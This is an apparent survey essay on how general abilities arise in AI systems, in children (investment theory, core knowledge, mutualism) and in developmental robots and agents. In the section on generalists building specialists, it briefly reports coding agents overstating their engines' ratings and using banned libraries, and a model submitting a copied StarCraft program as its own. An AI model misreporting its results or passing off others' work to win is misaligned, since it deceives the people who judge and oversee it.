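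Small models can also be generalists. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the cost of answering medical questions with twelve models of different sizes. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $3.29 per thousand correct answers and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32, while their accuracy differed by about one percentage point. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a general model that is small by current standards, so much of the saving that people attribute to specialisation may come from size alone. Most of the other small models scored well below human experts.

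Which general model gives the best value also depends on the task. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues had language models from five companies play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of deception, without outside tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was best at chess and one of the two best at Werewolf, but it lost money at poker, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won the most. Broadly the same models offered good value at chess and Werewolf, but the order was different for poker. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) concludes that buyers now need to choose a *routing policy*, a rule for sending each task to a suitable model, instead of a single model.

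### Generalists that call or write specialists

A general system that can use a specialist does not need to outperform it. A language model asked for the best move in a chess position can pass the position to Stockfish and report the answer. In *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, Torres Montoya (2018) argues that the purpose of general intelligence is to find a workable solution to a new problem and, if necessary, build an efficient specialist for it. On this view, a generalist can beat an existing specialist only by building a better one.

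In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write chess engines in 17 programming languages, without giving them any advice about chess. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language. A typical first version in a mainstream language cost about $2 to $30. The best engines, all in mainstream languages, reached ratings of 1900 to 2100, which is strong for a club player but far below Stockfish.

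The agents were much worse at judging their work. They overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to about 1,100 points, mainly because they tested the engines in too few games and with too little time per move. An agent that overestimates its engine may stop improving it too early. A few engines also relied on an existing chess library, although the agent was supposed to write the chess program itself.

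Something similar happened in a contest where language models have an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. According to *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (Spider's Web, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was losing to the best programs written by people, so it downloaded one of them, Stardust, and entered it as its own. The organiser removed the copied program and restored Astra's. A few hours later he reported that Astra's own program could beat opponents in the top category. Downloading Stardust broke the spirit of the contest, but outside a contest, using an existing program would often be the sensible choice.

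### Many services as one general system

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become fully general without any single general agent. He described a large collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking a proof. One of these services would develop new services, so if no existing service could do a task, the collection could produce one that did.

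This last feature distinguishes Drexler's proposal from the robot with a big switch, which can run only the programs already installed. One objection is that a service able to develop any other service would have to understand a very wide range of tasks, so it would be the general system that Drexler claims is unnecessary. He answers that development also divides into limited jobs, such as collecting data, training a model and testing the result. The chess experiment partly supports this answer. Building a new specialist on request already takes few resources, but the testing was unreliable, and a collection of services would depend on tests to identify which of its parts work.

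A system that combines specialists also has to send each request to the right one. Suppose its specialists succeed at 95% of the tasks meant for them and 40% of those sent to them by mistake, while a single generalist succeeds at 88% of all tasks. The combined system is better only if it sends more than about 87% of requests to the right specialist. This may be easy when it only has to tell a chess position from a protein sequence. It is harder with a request such as planning a family's move abroad, because tax, schooling and several people's wishes are all involved, and a decision about one affects the others.

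Better experiments could settle more of the disagreement between those who favour specialists and those who expect general models to replace them. Researchers could train one model on task A, another on task B and a third on both, with the same design and the same total data and computation, then repeat the comparison with larger models and less similar tasks. If the specialists' lead shrinks as the models grow, the tasks were mainly competing for limited capacity. If the joint model overtakes them, the tasks share useful structure. If the specialists' lead persists at every size, Goldfeder and colleagues have the better account. To test Drexler's proposal, researchers could give a collection of specialists and a single general model the same budget and a stream of tasks that neither set of developers had seen. The budget would need to cover building new specialists, routing requests and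 correcting mistakes, as well as producing each answer.

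## How general abilities develop in children

A newborn can do very little, but most adults can cook, argue, do sums and find their way home. Psychologists disagree about how children develop this range of abilities. Some think that children start with a general ability and use it to learn particular skills. Others think that children start with specialised abilities, and that general competence comes later as these combine, change or strengthen one another.

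### Investing a general ability

Raymond Cattell, one of the psychologists behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, proposed *investment theory*. On this theory, children invest their fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, in whatever home, school and their own interests offer. Over the years, this investment produces crystallised abilities such as a large vocabulary or a knowledge of algebra. Children with more fluid ability tend to gain more in every subject, which would explain why test scores correlate. The correlations are imperfect because children also differ in their opportunities and in what they choose to work at.

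Investment theory predicts that children with higher fluid ability will later gain more knowledge, but that knowledge will not improve fluid ability. Burkart and colleagues judged in 2017 that the theory had considerable support. The evidence reviewed in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) looks more mixed. In one study of preschool children, executive functions at the start of the year predicted gains in vocabulary, but vocabulary did not predict gains in executive functions. Other studies found no effect, or only the reverse one. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (2024) compares eight studies that followed children or adolescents over time. Their findings also differ on what predicts growth in crystallised ability.

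Investment theory also explains little about where fluid ability comes from, though it explains how this general ability becomes a set of skills.

### Core knowledge in infants

Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists think that infants start with separate systems for objects, for other agents and their goals, for number and for the geometry of places. They call these systems *core knowledge*. Each one handles a limited kind of information in its own way.

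Babies can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long babies look at things. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll on a small stage, hid it behind a screen and then put a second doll behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Wynn concluded that they had expected two. A more cautious explanation is that they tracked individual objects and noticed that one was missing, which doesn't require arithmetic.

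Five-month-olds have already had time to learn, so Véronique Izard and colleagues tested newborns in 2009. The babies heard sequences with a fixed number of sounds, then looked longer at pictures that showed the same number of objects. This is better evidence that a rough sense of number is present from birth, although it doesn't show how much of later mathematics depends on that sense.

If the systems start out separate, something has to connect them, and Spelke suggested that language does. In 1994 Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned a child around until they lost their bearings. The shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite corners, and the blue wall shows which is right. Toddlers searched both corners about equally often, as if they could not combine the colour with the shape, while adults went to the right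 one. On Spelke's account, a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" lets older children combine the two kinds of information.

However, Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe found in 2002 that young children did use the coloured wall when the room was larger. The children were too young to have mastered phrases of that kind, so language can't be the only way to combine colour and shape. This counts against the idea that the geometry system is closed to all other information, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that babies are born with some expectations about objects and number.

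### Modules that develop

In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the British developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith agreed that infants are not blank slates but argued that they start with only slight biases, such as a tendency to attend to faces and speech. She thought that modules form gradually as the brain repeatedly processes the same kind of input, so many adult modules would be products of learning and practice.

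She also described *representational redescription*, a process that makes knowledge more general. A child first learns to do a task with a procedure that runs as a single unit, and can't use the knowledge in it for anything else. The mind then re-encodes that knowledge in a simpler and more explicit form that other tasks can draw on, and eventually the child can put it into words. Karmiloff-Smith thought that this often happens after a child has mastered a task, so failure doesn't drive it.

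Her best-known evidence comes from an experiment with Bärbel Inhelder, published in 1974. Children between four and nine tried to balance blocks on a narrow metal bar. Some blocks balanced in the middle, but others had a hidden weight at one end.

| Typical age | Ordinary blocks | Blocks with a hidden weight | How the children went about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Succeed | Succeed | Slide each block until it feels steady |
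| 6–7 | Succeed | Fail | Put every block on the bar at its middle |
| 8–9 | Succeed | Succeed | Start from the middle and allow for weight |

The six-year-olds did worse than the four-year-olds at balancing blocks. When a weighted block fell, they put it back at its middle, and many eventually said it couldn't be balanced. Karmiloff-Smith argued that they had formed a rule, "things balance in the middle", and trusted it more than what they could feel. The rule was wrong for some blocks, but a child can apply a rule to a new object or explain it to a friend, and can't do either with the feel of one particular block.

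The result shows that knowledge can become more general while performance gets worse, so measuring only success would give the wrong idea of these children's development. It is weaker evidence that the mind automatically redescribes its knowledge, because the older children may have learned the rule from adults or from playing on seesaws. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder also inferred some of the changes by comparing children of different ages, not by following the same children over time.

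Karmiloff-Smith later asked children to draw a house or a man that doesn't exist. The younger ones mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left one out. Older children also moved parts or added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. She concluded that the younger children had a drawing procedure they couldn't interrupt. But Zhi, Thomas and Robinson found in 1997 that many young children could draw a man with two heads once they had seen an example, so part of the difficulty may have been thinking of something to draw.

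### Abilities that help each other grow

According to the *mutualism* model, children's test scores correlate because their abilities help one another develop. A better memory may help a child learn strategies, and better strategies may help the child use their memory more efficiently. The model requires neither a general ability nor a process that makes knowledge general. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) borrowed the idea from ecology. In a healthy lake, the water is clear and there are many kinds of plants and fish. Ecologists can explain this by how the parts of the lake affect one another, without looking for a single quality that all good lakes share.

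The model describes the growth of each mental process *i* with the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of process *i*, and the left-hand side is how fast it is growing. The parameter *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth, and *K*ᵢ is the limit the process would reach by itself, which might depend on the brain tissue that supports it. The weight *M*ᵢⱼ is how much process *j* helps process *i*. Without the last term, each process would grow quickly at first, then slow down and stop at its own limit. The last term adds the help from the other processes, which raises the final level above that limit.

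Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Suppose there are only two processes, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.3. The final level of vocabulary is then its own limit plus 0.3 times the final level of reasoning, and the same holds the other way round. Solving the two equations together gives

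$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + 0.3K_2}{0.91}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + 0.3K_1}{0.91}.$$

| Child | Limit for vocabulary | Limit for reasoning | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 14.9 | 16.5 |

Child B's only advantage over child A is a higher limit for vocabulary, but B also ends up better at reasoning. Suppose that the two limits are independent across a large group of children and have equal variance. The variance of each final level is then proportional to 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, and the covariance between them to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The correlation is therefore 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, even though none of these children has a general ability that affects both scores.

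With more processes, much weaker help can still produce correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and mutual help of only 0.05 produced correlations of about 0.5. The correlations remained mostly positive even when about a fifth of the influences were harmful. When the processes formed four groups, with strong help within groups and weak help between them, factor analysis produced four narrower factors with a general factor above them, much as it does in people.

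In another simulation, people's processes did not help each other, but the limits of those processes correlated at 0.5, as they might if each person had a single general resource. The test scores looked almost the same as when the processes did help each other, so researchers have to follow people as they develop to tell the explanations apart.

In 1949 Nancy Bayley reported that test scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. This well-known finding doesn't help us choose between the mutualism model and the simulation with correlated limits, because both predict it. They use the same growth curve, so in both, a child's final levels don't depend on where the processes started or how fast they grew.

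### Following the same children over time

If vocabulary and reasoning help each other, children who are ahead in one should gain more in the other. Kievit and colleagues tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom retook the vocabulary and reasoning tests about a year and a half later. They compared three statistical models. In the first, a general factor drove both abilities. In the second, reasoning helped vocabulary but not the reverse, as in investment theory. In the third, each helped the other.

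The model with mutual help fitted the data best by a wide margin. Among people with the same initial reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, with a standardised effect of 0.20. The effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains was 0.14. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about ages 6, 7 and 8. The effects were stronger, between 0.22 and 0.45, as the earlier paper had predicted for younger children. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022) reports effects of 0.13 to 0.28 between ages 7 and 13, in a sample that included children with language disorder.

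The agreement between these studies is impressive, but they may share a statistical error. Suppose two teenagers get the same reasoning score, and one has a much larger vocabulary. People with large vocabularies usually reason well, so that teenager is more likely than the other to have done worse than usual on the reasoning test. Their score will probably rise next time, even if their reasoning has not improved. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more typical ones.

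Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, simulated people whose abilities never changed, yet this kind of analysis still showed one ability improving the other. They then reanalysed the data on the 14- to 25-year-olds in two ways. First, they reversed the order of the two tests. A real effect should then have changed sign, but the estimates stayed positive, though no longer statistically significant. Second, they stopped comparing people with the same initial reasoning score, and the estimated effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02.

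This is a serious objection to the first study, especially as average scores rose by less than a point on either test, so much of the change that the model had to explain may have been luck. But the figure of −0.02 does not rule out mutual help. People with large vocabularies also tended to start with higher reasoning scores, and people near their limit have less room to improve, so slower growth could cancel out real help from vocabulary. The mutualism equation also makes growth depend on a process's own present level, which is a good reason to take that level into account. The children between 6 and 8 were developing faster, so luck should matter less in their results. Kievit and colleagues also corrected for measurement error in the children's scores, and the results hardly changed. However, the correction was based on how consistent a child's answers were within a test, so it would not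 account for a child doing worse than usual on the whole test that day.

The same dispute has continued with other abilities. In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that associative learning (forming links between pieces of information) and fluid intelligence reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to it. Only the type of model used in the original study suggested that either ability increased the other, and the effect was statistically significant in just one direction. A model with no direct influence between the abilities fitted the data very well.

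Other studies suggest that any mutual help is uneven. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, followed German primary school children for four years. Cognitive ability had small to moderate effects on later mathematics scores, while mathematics had smaller but slightly growing effects on later cognitive ability. This pattern is closer to investment theory, though mutualism does not require the effects to be equal. Only 366 of the 1,726 children had complete data, so the results may not apply to those who moved school or were often absent. Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills*, studied a group of infants that included children with developmental delays. Language and fine motor skills improved together, but neither seemed to cause gains in the other.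 A common cause, such as general maturation of the brain, would explain that better than mutual help.

### Whether abilities become more distinct with age

The accounts also differ over how correlations between abilities should change as children grow. If children invest a general ability in different subjects, their abilities should become more distinct, which psychologists call *age differentiation*. If separate processes help each other grow, the correlations should start low and rise.

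Correlations between test scores seem to be low in infancy. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants at 7 and 12 months in which the tests correlated much less than in older children. This fits mutualism, and it also fits core knowledge, since separate systems need not be equally good in the same baby. But tests for infants are very noisy, and noise lowers correlations whichever theory is right.

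After infancy, abilities show no clear trend towards becoming more or less distinct with age. A 1970 review of more than 50 studies found some in which abilities became more distinct, some in which they became less distinct and many with no pattern. John Carroll reanalysed 12 sets of data in 1993 and found the same number of factors at nearly every age. Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2009 analysis of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101 gave no clear answer about age, but he found that abilities were more distinct among abler people, as Spearman's law of diminishing returns predicts. Age trends are hard to measure partly because a four-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same test, so a change in the correlations may come from the change of test.

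These results count against any theory that predicts a large and steady separation of abilities during childhood. They do little to test mutualism, because its prediction depends on how strongly abilities help each other develop. In the simulations, a strength of 0.05 made the correlations rise for most of childhood and then fall, while a strength of 0.065 made them rise very early and then stay the same.

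### Training working memory

A more direct test is to improve one ability and see whether others improve too. Psychologists call gains on tasks similar to the practised one *near transfer* and gains on very different tasks *far transfer*. Working memory seemed a good candidate for far transfer, because it correlates with *g* at about 0.72 on average, according to Burkart and colleagues.

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that young adults who practised a memory task called the n-back improved on a test of reasoning. The person watches a sequence of items and has to notice when an item matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or between three and four IQ points.

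People who know they are receiving brain training may try harder on the second test, so it's better to compare them with people who have also spent the time on some plausible activity. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but when the comparison group had also done some activity, there was no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic. Burkart and colleagues were more hopeful a year later, writing that some kinds of training could raise general intelligence, but the reviews they cited for this were from 2010 to 2012.

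The lack of far transfer is strong evidence against treating working memory as a general resource that a few weeks of practice can enlarge. It does little to undermine investment theory, which does not require that practice can increase fluid ability. It also fits Karmiloff-Smith's view that new knowledge is at first tied to the task in which a person learned it.

The result is a problem for mutualism but does not refute it. If training strengthened working memory, other abilities should eventually improve too. However, people may only be learning tricks for the memory task, such as grouping the items. The equation also implies that a temporary boost fades, because final levels depend only on each ability's limit and how strongly the abilities improve one another. To have a lasting effect, training would have to raise a limit, and nobody knows how to check whether it has.

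### The effect of schooling

School takes up far more of a child's time than any training programme, and it covers many skills at once. Children who stay longer at school have higher IQ scores, but this could be because abler children choose to stay. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis therefore included only studies that addressed this problem in some way. It covered 42 datasets on more than 600,000 people.

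| Type of study | How it separates schooling from earlier ability | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | Compares people who had the same score before their schooling differed | 1.2 IQ points |
| Change of law | Uses reforms that made pupils stay at school longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Age cut-off | Compares children born just before and just after the date that decides their school year | 5.2 IQ points |

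The studies of legal reforms are especially convincing because the pupils did not choose the extra schooling. The figure from age cut-offs may be larger partly because the children took the tests soon after the lessons. Even so, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found effects on every broad category of ability they examined, and some lasted into old age. A review that Psyciencia summarises also concludes that academic teaching improves children's reasoning and executive functions.

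These gains need not come from an increase in *g*. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a wider set of tests at about 70. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without changing *g*. A child may learn vocabulary in one lesson and practise abstract reasoning in another.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the strict form of investment theory, in which knowledge and teaching do not improve fluid ability. Mutualism can easily explain them, but so can the simpler idea that school teaches many separate skills. To decide between the two, researchers would need to teach one subject intensively for several years and look for gains in abilities the lessons never used.

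### Rewired ferrets

None of these studies shows whether parts of the brain are built for particular domains from the start. Mriganka Sur and colleagues investigated this in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature. They removed the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

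Cells in the auditory cortex began to respond to light. Many responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, and those that responded best to similar angles lay close together. This map of angles was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the animals could see with this tissue. They rewired only one side of the brain, which receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a drink when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, at first showing the light only to the normal side. When they later showed it to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the light spout, so they seemed to see the light rather than hear it. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could no longer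 do this.

In *Developmental Robots*, Weng and Zhang cite these experiments as evidence that the brain is less task-specific than people commonly believe, although they mistakenly describe the animals as primates. They ask how the brain can organise itself by methods general enough to handle either speech or vision, depending on the input, and they have tried to build robots that develop similarly.

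The experiments are good evidence for Karmiloff-Smith's claim that experience helps to make brain areas specialised, and they rule out the idea that the auditory cortex can only process sound. But they do not show that cortex can learn anything equally well. The ferrets' vision was less sharp than normal, and sight and hearing both require the brain to pick out patterns in a stream of signals. The experiments are also compatible with core knowledge, because inborn expectations about objects or number might depend on other parts of the brain or on the connections between them. The rewired cortex also became specialised for vision, so a flexible way of learning can still lead to specialisation.

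## How general abilities develop in machines

If the same brain tissue can learn to process either sound or light, perhaps one computer program could learn many unrelated tasks. Mriganka Sur, who led the ferret experiments, made this case in 2001 with Weng, McClelland and four others in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. They proposed that engineers should stop building robots for particular tasks and instead write a *developmental program*, which starts running when someone first switches the robot on and lets it learn whatever people later decide to teach it.

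### A program written before the tasks are known

The proposal rejects three older ways of building intelligent machines: programming them by hand, training them for one task, and evolving them. A robot that has to find its way around a building shows the differences.

An engineer who programs a robot by hand studies the task, decides that the robot needs the concept of a location, lists the locations and writes rules for moving between them. With task-specific learning, the engineer still designs the list, but a learning algorithm estimates some numbers from data, such as how often a left turn at the lift leads to the stairs. In evolutionary search, a computer tries out many variants of a control program, usually in simulation, then keeps and alters those that do best on a measure that someone still has to choose.

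With a developmental program, the engineer knows only the general conditions, such as whether the robot will work on land or under water. The program forms its own categories from camera images and motor signals, and none of them has to correspond to a location. Weng and Zhang express the difference in two formulas:

$$A = H(E, T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(0) = H(E).$$

*H* is the human designer, *E* the general conditions and *T* the task. In the first formula, the designer uses *E* and *T* to produce the finished machine, *A*. In the second, the designer produces *A*(0), the robot when it is first switched on, without knowing *T*. *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, a white paper by the same seven researchers (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2000), calls a program written without knowledge of the task *task-nonspecific*.

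The robot doesn't start as a blank slate, though, since its program is written for particular sensors and motors. Weng and Hwang, in *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, also allow inborn reflexes. A baby turns its head towards a touch on the cheek, whether it comes from a nipple or a finger, so they do not count this reflex as a task-specific skill. But the reflex presumably evolved because it helps babies feed, so there is no sharp line between a general reflex and built-in knowledge of a task.

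### What SAIL learned

Weng's group at Michigan State University tested the idea on SAIL, a human-sized robot on a wheelchair base with two cameras, an arm and touch sensors. About ten times a second, SAIL compared its current and recent camera images with situations stored in its memory and carried out the action linked to the best match. The memory was a tree that sorted situations from coarse groups into finer ones. The tree gave weight to features that predicted which action to take, so SAIL learned to ignore posters and reflections on the floor.

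| Skill | How people taught it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following corridors | Pushed the robot around one floor for ten laps | Reliable, except for occasional mistakes at five places where large windows overexposed the cameras |
| Aiming its cameras at a familiar object and reaching for it | Moved the cameras and arm through touch sensors | Centred the object reliably after three rounds of training |
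| Obeying spoken commands | Spoke a command and triggered the right action, for 15 to 30 minutes | About 90% correct |
| Combining gripper movements | Gave a new command, followed by commands for movements it knew | The new command alone produced the whole sequence |

One trip was usually enough for a straight corridor, but a corner took about ten. The researchers didn't rewrite the program between tasks, which was unusual for a robot at the time.

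SAIL was still a long way from general competence. In most of these tasks, it only had to connect sensor readings with an action that a teacher had demonstrated. SAIL's developers also chose the tasks, so the tasks would not clearly pass Chollet's stricter test of being new to the developers. Weng and Hwang say that learning to aim at an object helped SAIL learn to reach for it, but they do not report that learning to follow corridors helped with either skill.

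They expected the design to scale up easily. Searching a tree takes time proportional to the logarithm of its size, so they calculated that a memory ten million times larger, roughly the size they estimated for a human brain, would need a computer only about twice as fast. They admitted that the estimate was rough, and it covers only how quickly the robot could find a stored situation. A larger memory, like a larger version of Chollet's lookup table, would not necessarily help with unfamiliar tasks.

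### Curiosity as learning progress

SAIL's teachers decided what it should practise. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) gave a robot a rule for choosing its own activities, as a baby on a play mat mostly does.

A robot that simply looked for surprises would get stuck. It could watch the static on an untuned television for ever, because it would never learn to predict the next pattern. The rule therefore rewards *learning progress*, the rate at which the robot's predictions improve:

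$$L = \bar{e}_{\text{before}} - \bar{e}_{\text{now}}.$$

Here ē(now) is the average squared error of the robot's latest predictions, typically about 25, and ē(before) is the same average taken 15 predictions earlier. Suppose a robot can choose between three activities.

| Activity | Error before | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Watching a wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
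| Pushing a ball | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The robot pushes the ball until it can predict where the ball will go. It then stops making progress, and another activity becomes more attractive.

The robot has to compare errors within one kind of activity. Otherwise it could get a reward by switching from the ball to the wall, because its average error would drop even if it had learned nothing. It therefore divides its experience into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. At first, all experience belongs to one region. When a region contains too many examples, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible.

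At each step, the robot lists some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to and usually picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress. Sometimes it picks an action at random, which lets it discover progress in other regions. After acting, it compares the outcome with its prediction and updates the region that action belongs to.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds near a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so its distance was easy to predict. Sounds in a second range made the toy stay still, so its distance depended on how the robot moved and was harder to predict. Sounds in the third range made the toy move at random. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds, then on the harder ones, and mostly avoided the unpredictable ones. It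 learned how its movements affected its distance from the toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that always acted at random.

In the Playground Experiment, researchers put a dog-shaped Sony AIBO robot on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite. In one run, it first looked around, then bit and swung in all directions, and only later aimed its bites at the toy it could bite and its swings at the toy it could knock. Nobody had set either as a goal. Of 200 simulated runs based on data from the robot, all included a period of regular successful biting, 78% included one of successful hitting, and 34% showed the complete sequence, from looking around to aimed biting and hitting. A later review, *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), describes a set-up in which an adult robot joined the learner on the mat.

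The experiments show that a general rule can produce a sensible order of practice, from simple activities to harder ones. They provide less evidence about breadth of ability. The designers supplied the movements, put visual tags on the toys and gave the robot three sensors, which detected a tagged object, something in its mouth and something swinging. The toys also returned to rest before each new action. Curiosity helped the robot explore this small set of possibilities but could not add to it.

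### From many training tasks to new ones

During *pretraining*, a program adjusts a large language model's parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Afterwards the model can often pick up a task from a few examples in a user's message, without any change to its parameters, which researchers call *in-context learning*. This might be real learning, or the model might only recognise which of its training tasks the examples resemble.

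It is hard to tell the two apart in ordinary text, because nobody can list the tasks the text contains. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a problem in which they could count the tasks exactly. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The model sees a list of eight input numbers, **x**, and has to predict

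$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_8x_8 + \text{noise}.$$

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on a fixed number of tasks, with new inputs and noise every time. It received up to 16 examples in a row from the same task and predicted each example's output, *y*, from the examples before it. The researchers then tested it on tasks that were not in its training.

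Researchers can compare its predictions with two ideal strategies. One allows only the hidden numbers from the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that better explain the examples. The other, ridge regression, treats the hidden numbers as draws from a bell curve, so they can take any value.

Suppose each task has one hidden number, and the training tasks are *w* = 1 and *w* = 3. The new task is *w* = 2.5, and its first example has *x* = 2 and *y* = 5. With the noise level used in the study, this example is nearly nine million times more likely under *w* = 3 than under *w* = 1, so the first strategy gives *w* = 3. More examples of the same kind only increase the odds in favour of 3. Ridge regression estimates *w* from the first example as 2/(2² + 0.25) × 5, or about 2.35. After four such examples its estimate is 2.46, and it keeps approaching 2.5 with more examples.

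With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if only those tasks existed. It did as well as possible on them and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and with enough of them it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

Raventós and colleagues found the threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks, by giving models more examples of each task without adding tasks. Below the threshold, the extra examples made a model more specialised in its training tasks, but above it they made the model better at new ones. The second result is surprising because the specialised strategy would still have given a lower error on the training tasks. The model became more general because it did not reach the best possible score on its training objective.

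The researchers trained a smaller model for four times as long to check whether the model had trained too briefly to memorise so many tasks. The smaller model's threshold did not move. Imprecise memory of the training tasks didn't explain the results either, since the transformer did better on new tasks than a strategy that imitated such memory by blurring each training task.

| Change | Effect on the number of tasks needed |
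|---|---|
| 16 hidden numbers instead of 8 | Roughly doubles |
| 32 hidden numbers instead of 8 | Roughly quadruples |
| Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small | Falls, but the model also predicts less well |
| Making a small model wider or deeper | Rises |

The number of tasks needed grew only in proportion to the number of hidden numbers, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. This suggests that a learner can become general within a domain without sampling all of it. However, a larger model may need a greater variety of tasks before it stops specialising.

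The test tasks were less novel than the paper's phrase "fundamentally new" suggests. Their hidden numbers were new but came from the same bell curve as those in the training tasks, and every task had the same form. The study does not show that the model could learn a curved relationship, much less an unrelated task such as a card game. Raventós and colleagues also say it is unclear how to count the tasks in a body of text, so nobody can use their threshold to decide whether a language model has seen enough variety. The result does refute the simple view that a model trained on a limited set of tasks can only choose among them.

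### XLand and its successors

DeepMind had already trained agents on many tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world it presented in 2021. A program generates XLand's landscapes and games, and the agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. The training system favoured games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time, an idea close to learning progress. The trained agents could make some headway in games that DeepMind had held back, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag. But all the games used a limited set of goals, such as being near a certain object or keeping an opponent in sight.

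AdA, which DeepMind presented in 2023, went further by hiding some of the rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to discover this. It got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, while its parameters stayed fixed. On new tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as human players did. Training on a larger pool of tasks made it better at adapting, which agrees with the regression results, though AdA's setting was much richer.

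Later agents started from language models. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses the company's Gemini model to play commercial video games. It could follow instructions in some games it had not trained on, and it improved by practising tasks that Gemini set and scored. This practice resembles the Playground robot's self-chosen practice, but it builds on broad pretraining, and a language model proposes the tasks.

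Researchers disagree about how much training by reward adds to a pretrained model. In 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models to make the number 24 from four playing cards, with every picture card worth ten. They then changed the values of the picture cards. Models trained by reward got somewhat better at the changed game, while models trained to copy worked solutions got worse.

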